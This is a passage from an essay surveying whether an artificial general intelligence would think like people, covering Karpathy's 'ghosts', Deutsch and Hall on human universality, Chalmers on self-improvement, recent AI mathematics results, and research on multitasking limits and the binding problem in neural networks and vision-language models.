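If they are right, at least two of the supposed advantages have drawbacks. That does not make step 2 sound, because engineers can decide when to impose a limit. They could train a machine through a narrow channel so that it had to learn to summarise, then widen the channel, which a person cannot do. Genewein and colleagues add that models trained on human writing already seem able to reason with human abstractions, but doubt whether this is enough to solve the problem Lawrence raises.

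### Ghosts and animals

The arguments so far concern what machines might be like. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) argues that the machines people are building do not resemble animals, because a different process produces them. He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Sutton wants something like Turing's child machine, which would learn from its own experience and never stop learning, and he thinks "if we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost done."

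Karpathy replies that squirrels do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Most of that ability comes from evolution, and much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. Engineers are not going to repeat evolution, so they first train models to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He calls the result a ghost, an imperfect replica distilled from human documents.

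Karpathy's essay *The space of minds* compares the pressures that shaped animal minds with those that shape language models. Natural selection favoured animals that survived, reproduced and got on with their group, and left them with fear, anger and a wish for status. Companies select language models first for predicting human text, then for solving problems that earn rewards, and increasingly for pleasing the average user. Failing badly at almost any task can kill an animal, so animals need broad competence, whereas a model that cannot count letters keeps running, so its abilities can be very uneven. Karpathy concludes that animal minds occupy one small region in a large space of possible minds, and that language models lie elsewhere in it.

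This is a good reason to expect differences, but it does not show how large they will be. Different pressures can lead to similar solutions when the problem is the same. Karpathy suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds, and planes have wings even though they do not flap them. He also told Patel that he keeps finding similarities between language models and people, which surprises him because nobody set out to build a human brain. He thinks further training could make the models more like animals, or that they could diverge and stay permanently different. His argument supports the claim that a machine can start from a different place than a child, but it leaves open where the machine ends up.

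### No single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, rejects the idea that intelligence is a ladder, with insects near the bottom, people some way up and superintelligence above them. Talk of "human-level" AI suggests such a ladder, and a machine climbing it would at some point have to be much like a person. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so one formula might give a system a score of 3.56 and another, just as reasonable, a very different one.

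For example, in the initial scores Lee reported for the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating overall and in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Someone who cared mostly about software would have ranked Claude Fable 5.1 higher.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind familiar to the degree that it thinks as people do, and otherwise strange. A system can be outwardly familiar, by behaving like a person, without being inwardly familiar, which is close to the difference between an ability match and a mechanism match. Their example is programs that label photographs, which usually give the labels people would give. But a change to a picture too slight for people to notice can make a program label it absurdly. Researchers led by Andrew Ilyas found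 that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see. The programs had learned to do a human task in a different way from people, and so made mistakes that people would not.

The two philosophers expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman skill with odd mistakes, without ever resembling a person overall. If so, a machine that acquires the last human ability will already be far beyond people in many others. Step 1 will be true of it, but it will never have had a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so step 3 will have little basis.

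But their argument against a single scale holds only while each side is better at some tasks, because a system that is better at everything ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. People are already better at fewer tasks than they used to be. Even a machine that surpassed people at everything could still be strange internally, which is what matters for step 2.

### Expert work without a childhood

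Mathematics offers some of the clearest evidence that a system can acquire expert abilities without growing up. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned to test AI systems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest level, Tier 4. Each author typically did a few weeks of research and turned the result into a question with an answer that a computer could check. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. An audit later corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The problem's author, Jay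 Pantone, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Genewein and colleagues list other recent work by AI systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch and a 500,000-line program translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. None of these systems had a human childhood or schooling, so human development is not the only way to reach expert ability, at least in mathematics and programming.

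Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, is relevant because the puzzles test learning rather than stored knowledge. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same model scored 62.7% in the standard test, which deletes that reasoning after every move. People remember what they have just tried, so the first setup is arguably closer to the human situation. But the puzzles have fixed rules, and the organisation that runs the test does not consider a high score proof of AGI.

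A defender of step 2 can reply that the abilities AI still lacks may be the ones that require development. Machines have little of a child's capacity to direct its own learning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that AI systems struggle with manual dexterity and with making sense of everyday scenes, both of which children practise for years before they study any mathematics. Astra scored only 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step office tasks. Perhaps AI has acquired the parts of human ability that people write down, and the rest can be acquired only by growing up.

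This could be true, but a simpler explanation fits the same pattern. The internet contains a great deal of mathematics and very little about how hard to grip an egg, so machines may lack data rather than a childhood. The reply also becomes weaker whenever machines gain an ability they had lacked. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that AI agents could not yet use a computer as an employee would or learn continually, and guessed that fixing all their weaknesses would take about a decade. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes a task. That ability did not require a childhood. Continual learning may turn out to require one, but anyone who thinks so should explain why it differs from the abilities that did not.

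The other difficulty is that these systems depended on humans. Karpathy admits that his ghosts are "muddled by humanity". Their first training material is all human text, people select the examples for later stages, and engineers choose the problems on which the models practise. The people who wrote the text had childhoods, so a language model may depend indirectly on billions of them. AlphaZero is a well-known exception, since it learned Go without seeing any human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. But Karpathy considers Go a harder version of tic-tac-toe, and doubts that the same method would work in the messier real world.

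A system that learns from the writing of people who grew up has still not grown up itself, so depending on human writing does not make step 2 true. The system may, however, learn some human habits. If Griffiths is right, the three shortages shaped much of what people write. Textbooks proceed in small steps because readers can follow only small steps, and proofs have lemmas partly because nobody can take in the whole argument at once. A model that learns from such writing may also work in small steps, and produce a proof much like Pantone's, without having the limits that made small steps necessary. People cannot give up working that way, but a machine without those limits might do so once it found something better.

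## The case that self-improvement cannot outrun human understanding

People may have universality, the power to understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and the right tools. If they do, an AGI could give up human ways of working and improve itself any number of times without having an idea that people could never understand. This would limit how far its ideas could diverge from human ones, whatever its childhood, memory or design had been.

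### An AGI as another person

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist Deutsch argues for this view in two ways. One argument starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of knowledge. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling cannot copy the whole performance without guessing what each action is for. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the learner must also criticise and replace them. Adjusting the probabilities of existing guesses never produces a new one. Deutsch thinks all explanatory knowledge comes from guessing and criticising, and that every mind that creates such knowledge must do it in fundamentally the same way. He therefore calls all such minds people, whether biological or artificial.

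This is a mechanism match, but a very abstract one. It requires an AGI to guess and criticise, which a machine could do without a human childhood or a brain-like design.

Deutsch's other argument comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, so an old laptop could run a supercomputer's programs, very slowly, if someone kept adding storage. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation, so human brains can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can remove both limitations.

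The argument from computation shows that a patient person with a pencil could work through every step of an AGI's reasoning, but not that the person would understand it. Similarly, the laptop can carry out every step of a program, and nobody would say that it understands the result. Deutsch himself reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create understanding. His conclusion therefore depends on the argument from Popper, which is a philosophical theory and not a theorem.

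Even if Deutsch is right that people could understand an AGI's ideas once it had them, they might strongly dislike its goals. He thinks an AGI must be free to choose them for itself. In the middle of a chess game, for instance, it might stop trying to win and play the most interesting moves instead. Without running it, nobody could prove from its initial state that it would never have a particular thought. Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are".

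His account of prehistory raises another difficulty. He believes that for hundreds of thousands of years people could create explanations but made almost no progress, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. So the ability to understand everything can evidently go unused for a very long time.

### Hall's two questions

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, uses "universality" in a slightly different sense, to mean a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He asks whether any mind could reach this level and, separately, whether the human mind has. If some mind could but the human mind has not, a machine might pass the point where people get stuck.

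Hall points out that being able to build one's equal does not imply being able to build one's superior. If people made an AI exactly as capable as themselves, it could make another at the same level, and so on forever without any improvement. Even a machine that did human work a thousand times faster might be limited to what humans can do.

There are several reasons to doubt that any mind is universal in Hall's sense. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn rapidly as children, in well-defined phases, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. AM and Eurisko, two early programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, came closer than others to open-ended learning, but they too stopped making progress. After decades of such failures, sceptics called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". There is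 also a theoretical worry that the strong inductive bias a learner needs to learn quickly restricts what it can learn.

Hall notes that evolution also searches for improvements and builds on what it finds, and it did not stop at single-celled life. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, yet their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, which suggests to him that they lacked some general ability modern humans have. People can also work around particular limits. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but people can learn to represent one and predict its properties.

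Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most convincing. Individual scientists forget things, may become set in their ways, and eventually die, but the community replaces its members and can try many biases at once. Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. Anyone who could build one human-level machine could also build a community of them. He concludes that universality is possible and has at least one example, though the average individual may fall just short of it.

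On this account, science as a whole has to keep up with the machines, though most individuals may not be able to. But the lack of a visible limit on what science can understand is weak evidence that no limit exists, because a community would not notice the ideas that none of its members could have. Hall raises the same problem for an individual's feeling of being able to learn anything.

Hall concluded that machines would differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively". He expected self-improvement to take off slowly because it would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and he thought the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers. AIs began doing research sooner than he expected. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a newsletter about mathematics and AI, reports that OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous agents to settle a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes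 equations, which describe how fluids flow. So large groups of machine researchers already exist, although solving a problem together is different from improving themselves without limit.

### From an equal to a superior

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives a reason to expect human-level AI to lead to more intelligent AI, but it depends on how people build the human-level AI. He calls a method extendible if it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain on a computer may not be extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is not a more intelligent one. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers says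 the same of ordinary programming and artificial evolution.

A machine that closely copies the brain's mechanisms might therefore be harder to improve than one that only matches human abilities. This gives some support to step 4 of the argument from shared constraints, but only for such machines. Even then, Chalmers thinks simulated brains would help people find an extendible method.

For improvement to continue, Chalmers also needs what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepts that this may fail. Suppose the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The total gain will never exceed about 21%, because

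1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes a similar pattern in programs that make other programs faster. Such a program can work on its own code, but the first attempt might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more it would stop improving. Yampolskiy considers it an open question whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

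Chalmers and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, so his improved machines must be better than people in some other way, perhaps at programming. Deutsch could accept this, because a better programmer may still write programs that people can understand. They disagree about whether a machine could ever have ideas that people could not understand with any amount of help. Chalmers finds it implausible that humans are already as intelligent as any system could be, but Deutsch needs only the weaker claim that there is no limit to what humans can understand, however slowly.

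Chalmers adds that self-improvement could in principle start below the human level. The forum post *AI self-improvement is possible* argues that every child is an example, because people use some of their mental systems to build and train others. Someone learning a new game, for instance, might begin by treating it as a familiar one and then adapt the skills they already have. The post uses this to explain why human children learn to walk more slowly than other animals, after rejecting two other explanations. The delay is probably not due to human brains using more steps for simple actions, since human reaction times are similar to those of other animals of the same size. Slow learning also doesn't seem to be a drawback of a better learning method, because exceptionally clever adults were usually ahead as children.

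One commenter replied that a long childhood is just biology, because a baby with a more developed brain would need another three months in the womb and its head would make birth very dangerous. That may explain why newborns are so helpless, but three months cannot account for a childhood of fifteen years or more. A more serious problem is that elimination works only if the list of explanations is complete, and this one omits Gopnik's idea that childhood is a protected time to explore. Adults also teach children, so children do not improve entirely by themselves.

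The post also discusses the objection that self-improvement must level off, since people and institutions do not keep improving themselves until they become ultra-intelligent. It answers that a few biological changes between early apes and humans produced an enormous gain in intelligence, which is not what we would expect if returns were diminishing. But evolution made those changes, whereas the objection concerns minds that improve themselves. Childhood may show that a mind can raise itself to an adult level, but not that it can keep improving beyond that.

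Childhood also complicates the claim that people can understand everything. A three-year-old cannot follow algebra, however slowly someone explains it, but can grow into a person who can. Adults might likewise understand a superintelligence only after changing into something very different from what they are now.

### When an explanation is too long

An explanation may be too long for anyone to follow even if every step is easy. At one step a minute, a proof with a hundred million steps would take about 1.7 million hours to read, and a human life lasts less than a million hours. People can also keep only a few things in mind at once, so they may forget the beginning of an argument before they reach the end.

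The usual reply is that people have been extending their memories for thousands of years by writing things down, and now by using computers. Mathematicians prove a difficult result once, name it, and afterwards use it as a single step. A team can divide a long proof among its members, and a computer can check all of it.

These methods work well, but some of them replace understanding with trust. Someone who relies on a computer's check knows that a result is true but may not know why. Writing down a complicated idea helps only if someone can divide it into pieces small enough to think about. People have done this with many ideas, but nobody has shown that it is always possible.

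A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, shows that people can check a proof before they understand it. An Anthropic employee announced it in November 2026, after working with Claude. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon verified the proof by computer and shortened its code to 300,000 lines, then to 76,000. Leading mathematicians were only starting to understand it. Someone who read one line a minute could finish the shorter version in about seven months of full-time work, but checking that each line follows from earlier ones would not reveal the main idea.

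### Mathematics as a test

The AI mathematics of October 2026 offers several tests of whether people can follow a machine's discoveries. The most encouraging for Deutsch and Hall is *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), which concerns two old problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take time proportional to n² and n³, and computer scientists had built a large body of theory on the assumption that nobody could lower those exponents. An internal Anthropic model found an algorithm that lowered both. In the published version, they are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

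The saving is tiny, about 1% for 3SUM with a million numbers, even before counting the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead. The algorithm's importance is theoretical. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it instead developed the algorithm in one session, writing 16 million tokens without human input.

Both human researchers had already tried similar approaches without success. They had tried to adapt a fast method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Such methods split a large multiplication into smaller ones, then split those again, like a branching tree. They normally compute the whole answer, but these problems need only scattered entries, so the model's algorithm follows only the branches that those entries require. This saves time because the algorithm uses a formula from 1981 in which many entries share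 the same branches, while the two researchers had tried other formulas.

Anthropic gave researchers the model's algorithm in September. By October, they had simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of the model's steps with known results, and developed a new version that can answer questions about single entries. They wrote the main part of their paper for non-experts. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved that result within weeks.

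So people could understand these discoveries. But Claude helped Alman and Vassilevska Williams write the paper and check the mathematics. They had also generated some slightly faster algorithms with Claude, but left them out because they were much more complicated. That makes sense in a paper for people to read, but a machine improving itself would have no reason to prefer the simpler algorithms.

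OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was harder to follow. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations, each giving the difference between two unknown numbers in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. According to the conjecture, even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning there is probably no efficient way to do it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, her husband, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), reports that she spent several weeks doing almost nothing but studying the proof. She worked with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with GPT-6 Astra.

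Moshkovitz sees the proof's innovation as a new code, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". A code is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors. Earlier attempts stalled using two older codes, one of them the Hadamard code. The new code avoids the limitations of both. She described OpenAI's write-up as not especially readable for human mathematicians, so she made a "mental map" of the proof. Her three-hour public lecture did not reach the part showing that the construction works.

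Aaronson had a similar experience with a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009 about the limits of quantum computers. A startup used a Claude model to prove it. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he announced it, but he believed it because a computer had checked it and other experts had understood it. Four of them had already written an explanation. This fits Hall's view that a community can understand what one member does not, even when that member helped pose the problem.

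Understanding a result is much easier than finding it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could understand the algorithm within weeks, but they had looked for it themselves without finding it. They and Moshkovitz showed that a machine's idea can be new to the best experts and still make sense to them, but not that people can work as a machine's equals.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because most of the problems came from people, who stated them in human terms, and the models had learned from human mathematics. An AGI that chose its own problems and invented its own concepts could be harder to follow. Deutsch might not count the October results as a test at all. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. He accepts that a future model would provide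 convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose that problem and how it found the answer.

Speed is a greater difficulty. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model behind the company's October release averaged three hours of computing per solution. The release covered 372 groups of results. The Unique Games proof alone took several experts weeks to understand, though many of the other results were probably easier. Aaronson wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest it all.

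A proof at least stays the same while people study it, whereas a self-improving system may not. Suppose it produces a new version of itself every T weeks, and people need U weeks to understand each version. After n versions, they will have understood nT/U of them and will be

n(1 − T/U)

versions behind. If T is one week and U is four, people will have understood 10 of the first 40 versions and will be 30 behind. Whenever U is larger than T, the gap grows without limit, even if every version is perfectly understandable. People could skip some versions, but only if the later ones made sense without the earlier ones.

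Deutsch answers that the technology that speeds up machines will also speed up human thought. Moshkovitz's use of Astra is an early example, although she still needed weeks. For people to keep up with a self-improving system, such help would have to reduce U as fast as the system reduced T, or someone would have to make the system wait.

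## Whether limits on working memory and multitasking come with general intelligence

People have a small working memory and find it hard to do two demanding tasks at once, such as planning a grocery list and doing mental arithmetic. An AGI need not have these limits if they only reflect how the human brain happens to be built. But some psychologists and neuroscientists think they result from a trade-off that makes it possible to generalise, or apply what one has learned to new situations. An AGI must be able to generalise, so if every system that does so has to make the same trade-off, an AGI will share at least these two structural constraints with people.

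An older explanation is that the brain has one central mechanism for demanding tasks, which can handle only one task at a time, like the single processor of an early computer. Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, find this unconvincing. The brain can combine hundreds of visual features into an object at once, and it lets people walk and talk at the same time, so it is hard to see why it would have only one such mechanism. They think demanding tasks interfere with each other because the tasks use the same representations.

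### Why sharing helps and why it hurts

Suppose a network can read words aloud and name the colour of the ink, and now has to learn to indicate a word by hand. It can learn this faster by reusing its existing representation of words than by building a new one for the task, because it only needs to connect the existing representation to hand movements.

Interference arises when the network has to name the ink colour aloud and indicate the word by hand at the same time. To indicate the word, it activates its representation of the word, which is also connected to speech. If the word "green" appears in red ink, the network may say "green" instead of "red". The two tasks have different inputs and outputs, but they interfere because the network can also read aloud.

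A network could avoid interference between tasks by keeping their representations separate, but it would learn less from its experience. Musslick and Cohen point out that nobody sees a bird fly and lay an egg at the same time. To learn that birds do both, a system needs one representation of birds that is active on both occasions. Engineers also often train a network on several related tasks because what it learns from one can improve its performance on the others.

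### Nine tasks, one at a time

*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) defines a task as a mapping from one kind of input to one kind of output, such as from colour to speech. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other, as reading aloud did in the example. A network's capacity is the size of the largest set of tasks in which no two conflict.

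Imagine a network that receives three kinds of input, the colour, shape and texture of an object, and can respond by speaking, pressing a key or pointing. Pairing each input with each response gives nine possible tasks. Suppose the network has learned all nine and uses one representation of each input for all three responses. Of the 36 possible pairs of tasks, 18 share an input or a response, so they conflict. The other 18 conflict through a third task. For example, naming the colour and pressing a key for the shape share neither an input nor a response, but the network has also learned to press a key for the colour, so the colour may trigger the wrong key. Since every pair conflicts, the network can do only one task at a time.

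If each task instead has its own representation and pathway, colour can reach the voice without reaching the keys. Two tasks still cannot use the same input or the same response at once, so the network can do at most three tasks together. In general, the maximum for a network with N inputs and K outputs is the smaller of N and K (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020, *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*). But the network with separate pathways needs nine internal representations instead of three, and it learns more slowly.

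The conflict comes from the other six tasks that the versatile network knows, not from sharing alone. A network that had learned only to name colours, press keys for shapes and point for textures could do all three at once, because no other task would link them. The theory therefore matters for AGI, which is versatile by definition.

To test their definitions, Petri and colleagues trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks each. They used the pattern of shared representations to predict, almost perfectly, how many tasks each network could do at once with at least 90% accuracy. However, they had fixed some of the connections so that tasks with the same input would share a representation. The experiment therefore shows how sharing representations affects multitasking, but not that a network has to share them.

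Making a network bigger helps it multitask less than one might expect. Petri and colleagues calculated that when tasks come up at random, the number a network can expect to do at once grows much more slowly than its size, so a larger network can use a smaller share of its abilities at the same time. The largest possible set of compatible tasks grows in proportion to the network's size, but in an unpredictable environment the tasks that come up together will rarely be the most compatible ones. The calculation treats any overlap between tasks as a complete conflict, whereas real interference comes in degrees. The predictions still held in the trained networks, where interference did vary in degree, but those networks were tiny.

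*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trade-off in a deeper network that controlled a simulated drone. The network had four tasks, each of which was to identify either the position or the type of an object from either a GPS location or a camera image. Training on one task at a time generally leads a network to share representations between tasks, while training on several at once leads it to separate them. How much a network can do at once therefore depends partly on its training.

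### When sharing is worth its cost

Sagiv and colleagues worked out when an agent should share. Their agent earns one point for each task it gets right. If it does several tasks in sequence, it loses C points on the second task because of the delay, 2C on the third, and so on. Sharing forces the agent to work in sequence but lets it learn faster. The two strategies are equally good when

C = 2E[α](1 − r) / E[α(α − 1)]

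Here α is the number of tasks that arrive together, and E stands for the average. The ratio r is the number of successes the agent would have over its lifetime with separate representations, divided by the number it would have with shared ones.

For example, suppose tasks always arrive in pairs and learning slowly would reduce the agent's successes by a fifth. Then r is 0.8 and C is 0.4, so sharing is better as long as the delay takes away less than 0.4 points. If tasks always arrive in fours, the threshold falls to about 0.13. Across a wide range of conditions, the simulated agent chose faster learning over the ability to multitask later.

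Musslick and Cohen think the brain makes a similar choice, which practice can later reverse. A new driver has to concentrate on driving, while an experienced one can also hold a conversation. In the laboratory, people respond more slowly to the second of two signals if it comes very soon after the first. Practising both tasks together can shrink or even remove this delay, probably because the brain gradually develops separate representations for them.

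They explain poor concentration in a similar way. The more strongly the brain commits to one task, the longer it takes to switch to another. Someone who has to switch often may therefore do better with a weaker commitment, even though it makes them easier to distract.

All this makes these limits look sensible for people, who, as Griffiths pointed out, have little time to learn. The case is weaker for machines. The longer an agent lives, the less its slow start matters, so r approaches 1 and the threshold approaches zero. Copying has the same effect, because a company can train a model once and run it many times. Copying also offers an easier solution that the formula leaves out. Two copies of a network can each do one task without interfering with each other, however much is shared within each copy. A computer can also save the exact state of an unfinished task and return to it later, so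 the trade-off between concentration and flexibility matters less.

### Keeping track of what belongs to what

The same reasoning may explain why people can attend to so few objects at once. Suppose someone sees a red car next to a grey house. If different groups of neurons represent red, grey, cars and houses, all four become active, and nothing in that activity indicates which object is red. The difficulty of tracking which features belong to which object when a system processes several objects together is called the binding problem.

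A brain could avoid the problem with a separate representation for every combination of features. But 50 colours and 1,000 kinds of object would then require 50,000 representations instead of 1,050, and learning something about red cars would not help with red bicycles. Representations that combine reusable parts, which researchers call compositional, are much more efficient and generalise better, but their parts can get mixed up. People mostly prevent this by attending to one object at a time. When they have to hurry, they sometimes report a red square in a picture that contains only a green square and a red circle.

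Working memory may fail for a similar reason. Musslick and Cohen describe a model in which each item has its own sensory network, but a common pool of randomly connected units keeps all the items active. The pool can hold any item, but items that share units disturb each other, so the memory can fail even when the pool has room left.

### A formula for the trade-off

*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) derives a mathematical limit on how well a system can both generalise and tell things apart. In the paper's simplest case, a system sees two items and then a third, the probe. In the generalisation test, the system has to choose the item more similar to the probe. In the identification test, the probe is the same as one of the items, and the system has to choose that item.

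The system's resolution is limited. It registers two items as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other, and otherwise it registers nothing. Let b be the fraction of all possible items that it registers as similar to any given item. The smaller b is, the closer the system comes to treating every item as unique.

In the generalisation test, the system gets the answer right if exactly one of the two items registers as similar to the probe. This happens with probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise the system has to guess. In the identification test, the correct item always registers as similar, but with probability b the other item does too, and then the system has to guess. Its chances of success are therefore

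generalisation: ½ + b − b²

identification: 1 − b/2

Generalisation is best when b is 0.5, where the system scores 75% on both tests. If b is 0.1, it scores 95% on identification but only 59% on generalisation, not much better than guessing. No value of b produces a high score on both. These formulas assume the possible items are evenly spread, and an uneven spread makes generalisation even harder.

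With n items instead of two, the chance of identifying the right one is

(1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

The table shows how quickly it falls.

| Number of items | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 86% | 47% |
| 8 | 71% | 25% |
| 16 | 51% | 12% |

When n is large, the chance of a right answer is about 1/(nb), so doubling the number of items halves it. If the system is tested once on each item, it will average fewer than 1/b right answers however many items there are. The average is below two when b is 0.5 and below ten when b is 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on the system's size, so if it describes brains and large networks correctly, both can distinguish only a few things at once as long as they generalise broadly.

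Nurisso and colleagues tested the theory on several kinds of network. A network that learned to recognise bird species became worse at it when the researchers gave more weight to judging how closely species were related, as the theory predicts. They also asked language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. The models were less accurate when that year was far from both birth dates, with a typical resolution of about 70 to 80 years. This supports the assumption of limited resolution, but it does not show that better generalisation makes identification worse.

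These laws depend on the theory's assumptions, although the paper's subtitle calls them universal. Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that a system with perfect precision could score almost perfectly on both tests. No real system has perfect precision, but engineers can often make a system more precise. A machine could also keep two records, a coarse one for judging similarity and an exact one for telling items apart. Finally, the theory assumes that representations are not compositional, so it does not yet cover the kind of representation that causes the binding problem.

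### The vision models of 2024

In 2024, the binding problem seemed to explain some strange failures of vision-language models, which take in or produce images as well as text. These models could describe complicated photographs but often could not count a few shapes. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) used tests that psychologists give people to study several of the best models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

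In one test, the models had to say whether a picture contained a particular object. They were perfect at finding a green circle among red circles, even when there were 50 of them. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder, because the models had to combine colour and shape. They were right about 90% of the time with five objects, but did much worse as the number grew. People show the same pattern when they have to answer quickly.

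The models could count up to about five objects accurately, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six onwards. Image generators such as DALL-E 3 had similar trouble drawing the right number of objects. People who have no time to count one by one can reliably judge numbers only up to a limit of four to six. The models that counted objects did best when every object had a different colour and shape, and worst when they all looked the same. This fits the theory, because objects with different features share fewer representations.

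Campbell and colleagues then measured the effect of overlapping features more directly. They looked for sets of three objects, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, that might lead a model to report a yellow X that was not there. The more of these sets a scene contained, the more mistakes the models made when describing it. Dividing a picture into several smaller ones helped. GPT-4v identified all the features in 85% of problems when the objects appeared together, and in 100% when each pair had its own picture.

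Campbell and colleagues saw the mistakes as evidence that the models had learned compositional representations, since a model with a separate representation for every combination should not mix up features. The mistakes alone are weak evidence, because poor vision could also cause them. But in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) later examined the representations inside Qwen2.5-VL. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar representations, as they would in a compositional system. The overall pattern correlated at 0.93 with that of an ideal compositional system and at 0.63 with that of a system that represents each combination separately. When the model searched for an object, its attention also went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target.

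### Getting round the limit

Some of the difficulty comes from the design of a particular model. Many vision models divide an image into patches and produce a representation of each patch and a single summary of the whole image. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information these representations contained about which colours went with which shapes. For images of 18 coloured shapes, the summary contained 48.5% of this information, while the patch representations together contained 92.2%. A system that uses only the summary will therefore lose information that the model had. However, these figures show what the researchers could extract from the representations, and the model itself might not use all of it.

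Haputhanthri and colleagues tried to solve the problem as people do, by making a model deal with objects one at a time. They trained some copies of Qwen2.5-VL to count the objects in a picture in a single step, and others to list each object's position, shape and colour before giving the total. Both kinds of model learned to count the objects in the training pictures, which had at most ten, but only the models that listed the objects could also count 11 to 15. The accuracy of the others fell to zero in that range.

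A search task had a similar result. The researchers trained models to find one target among 49 other objects, then tested them with more targets, which should have been easier. The models that pointed still did well, but those that answered directly got worse, probably because they had learned a shortcut that worked only on the training pictures. Pointing also helped on photographs of real scenes, though both kinds of model made many mistakes. The method needed training examples for each task, so it is not yet a general solution.

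By 2026, leading models had largely overcome this limit on search tasks. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, about the rate expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both right 98% of the time.

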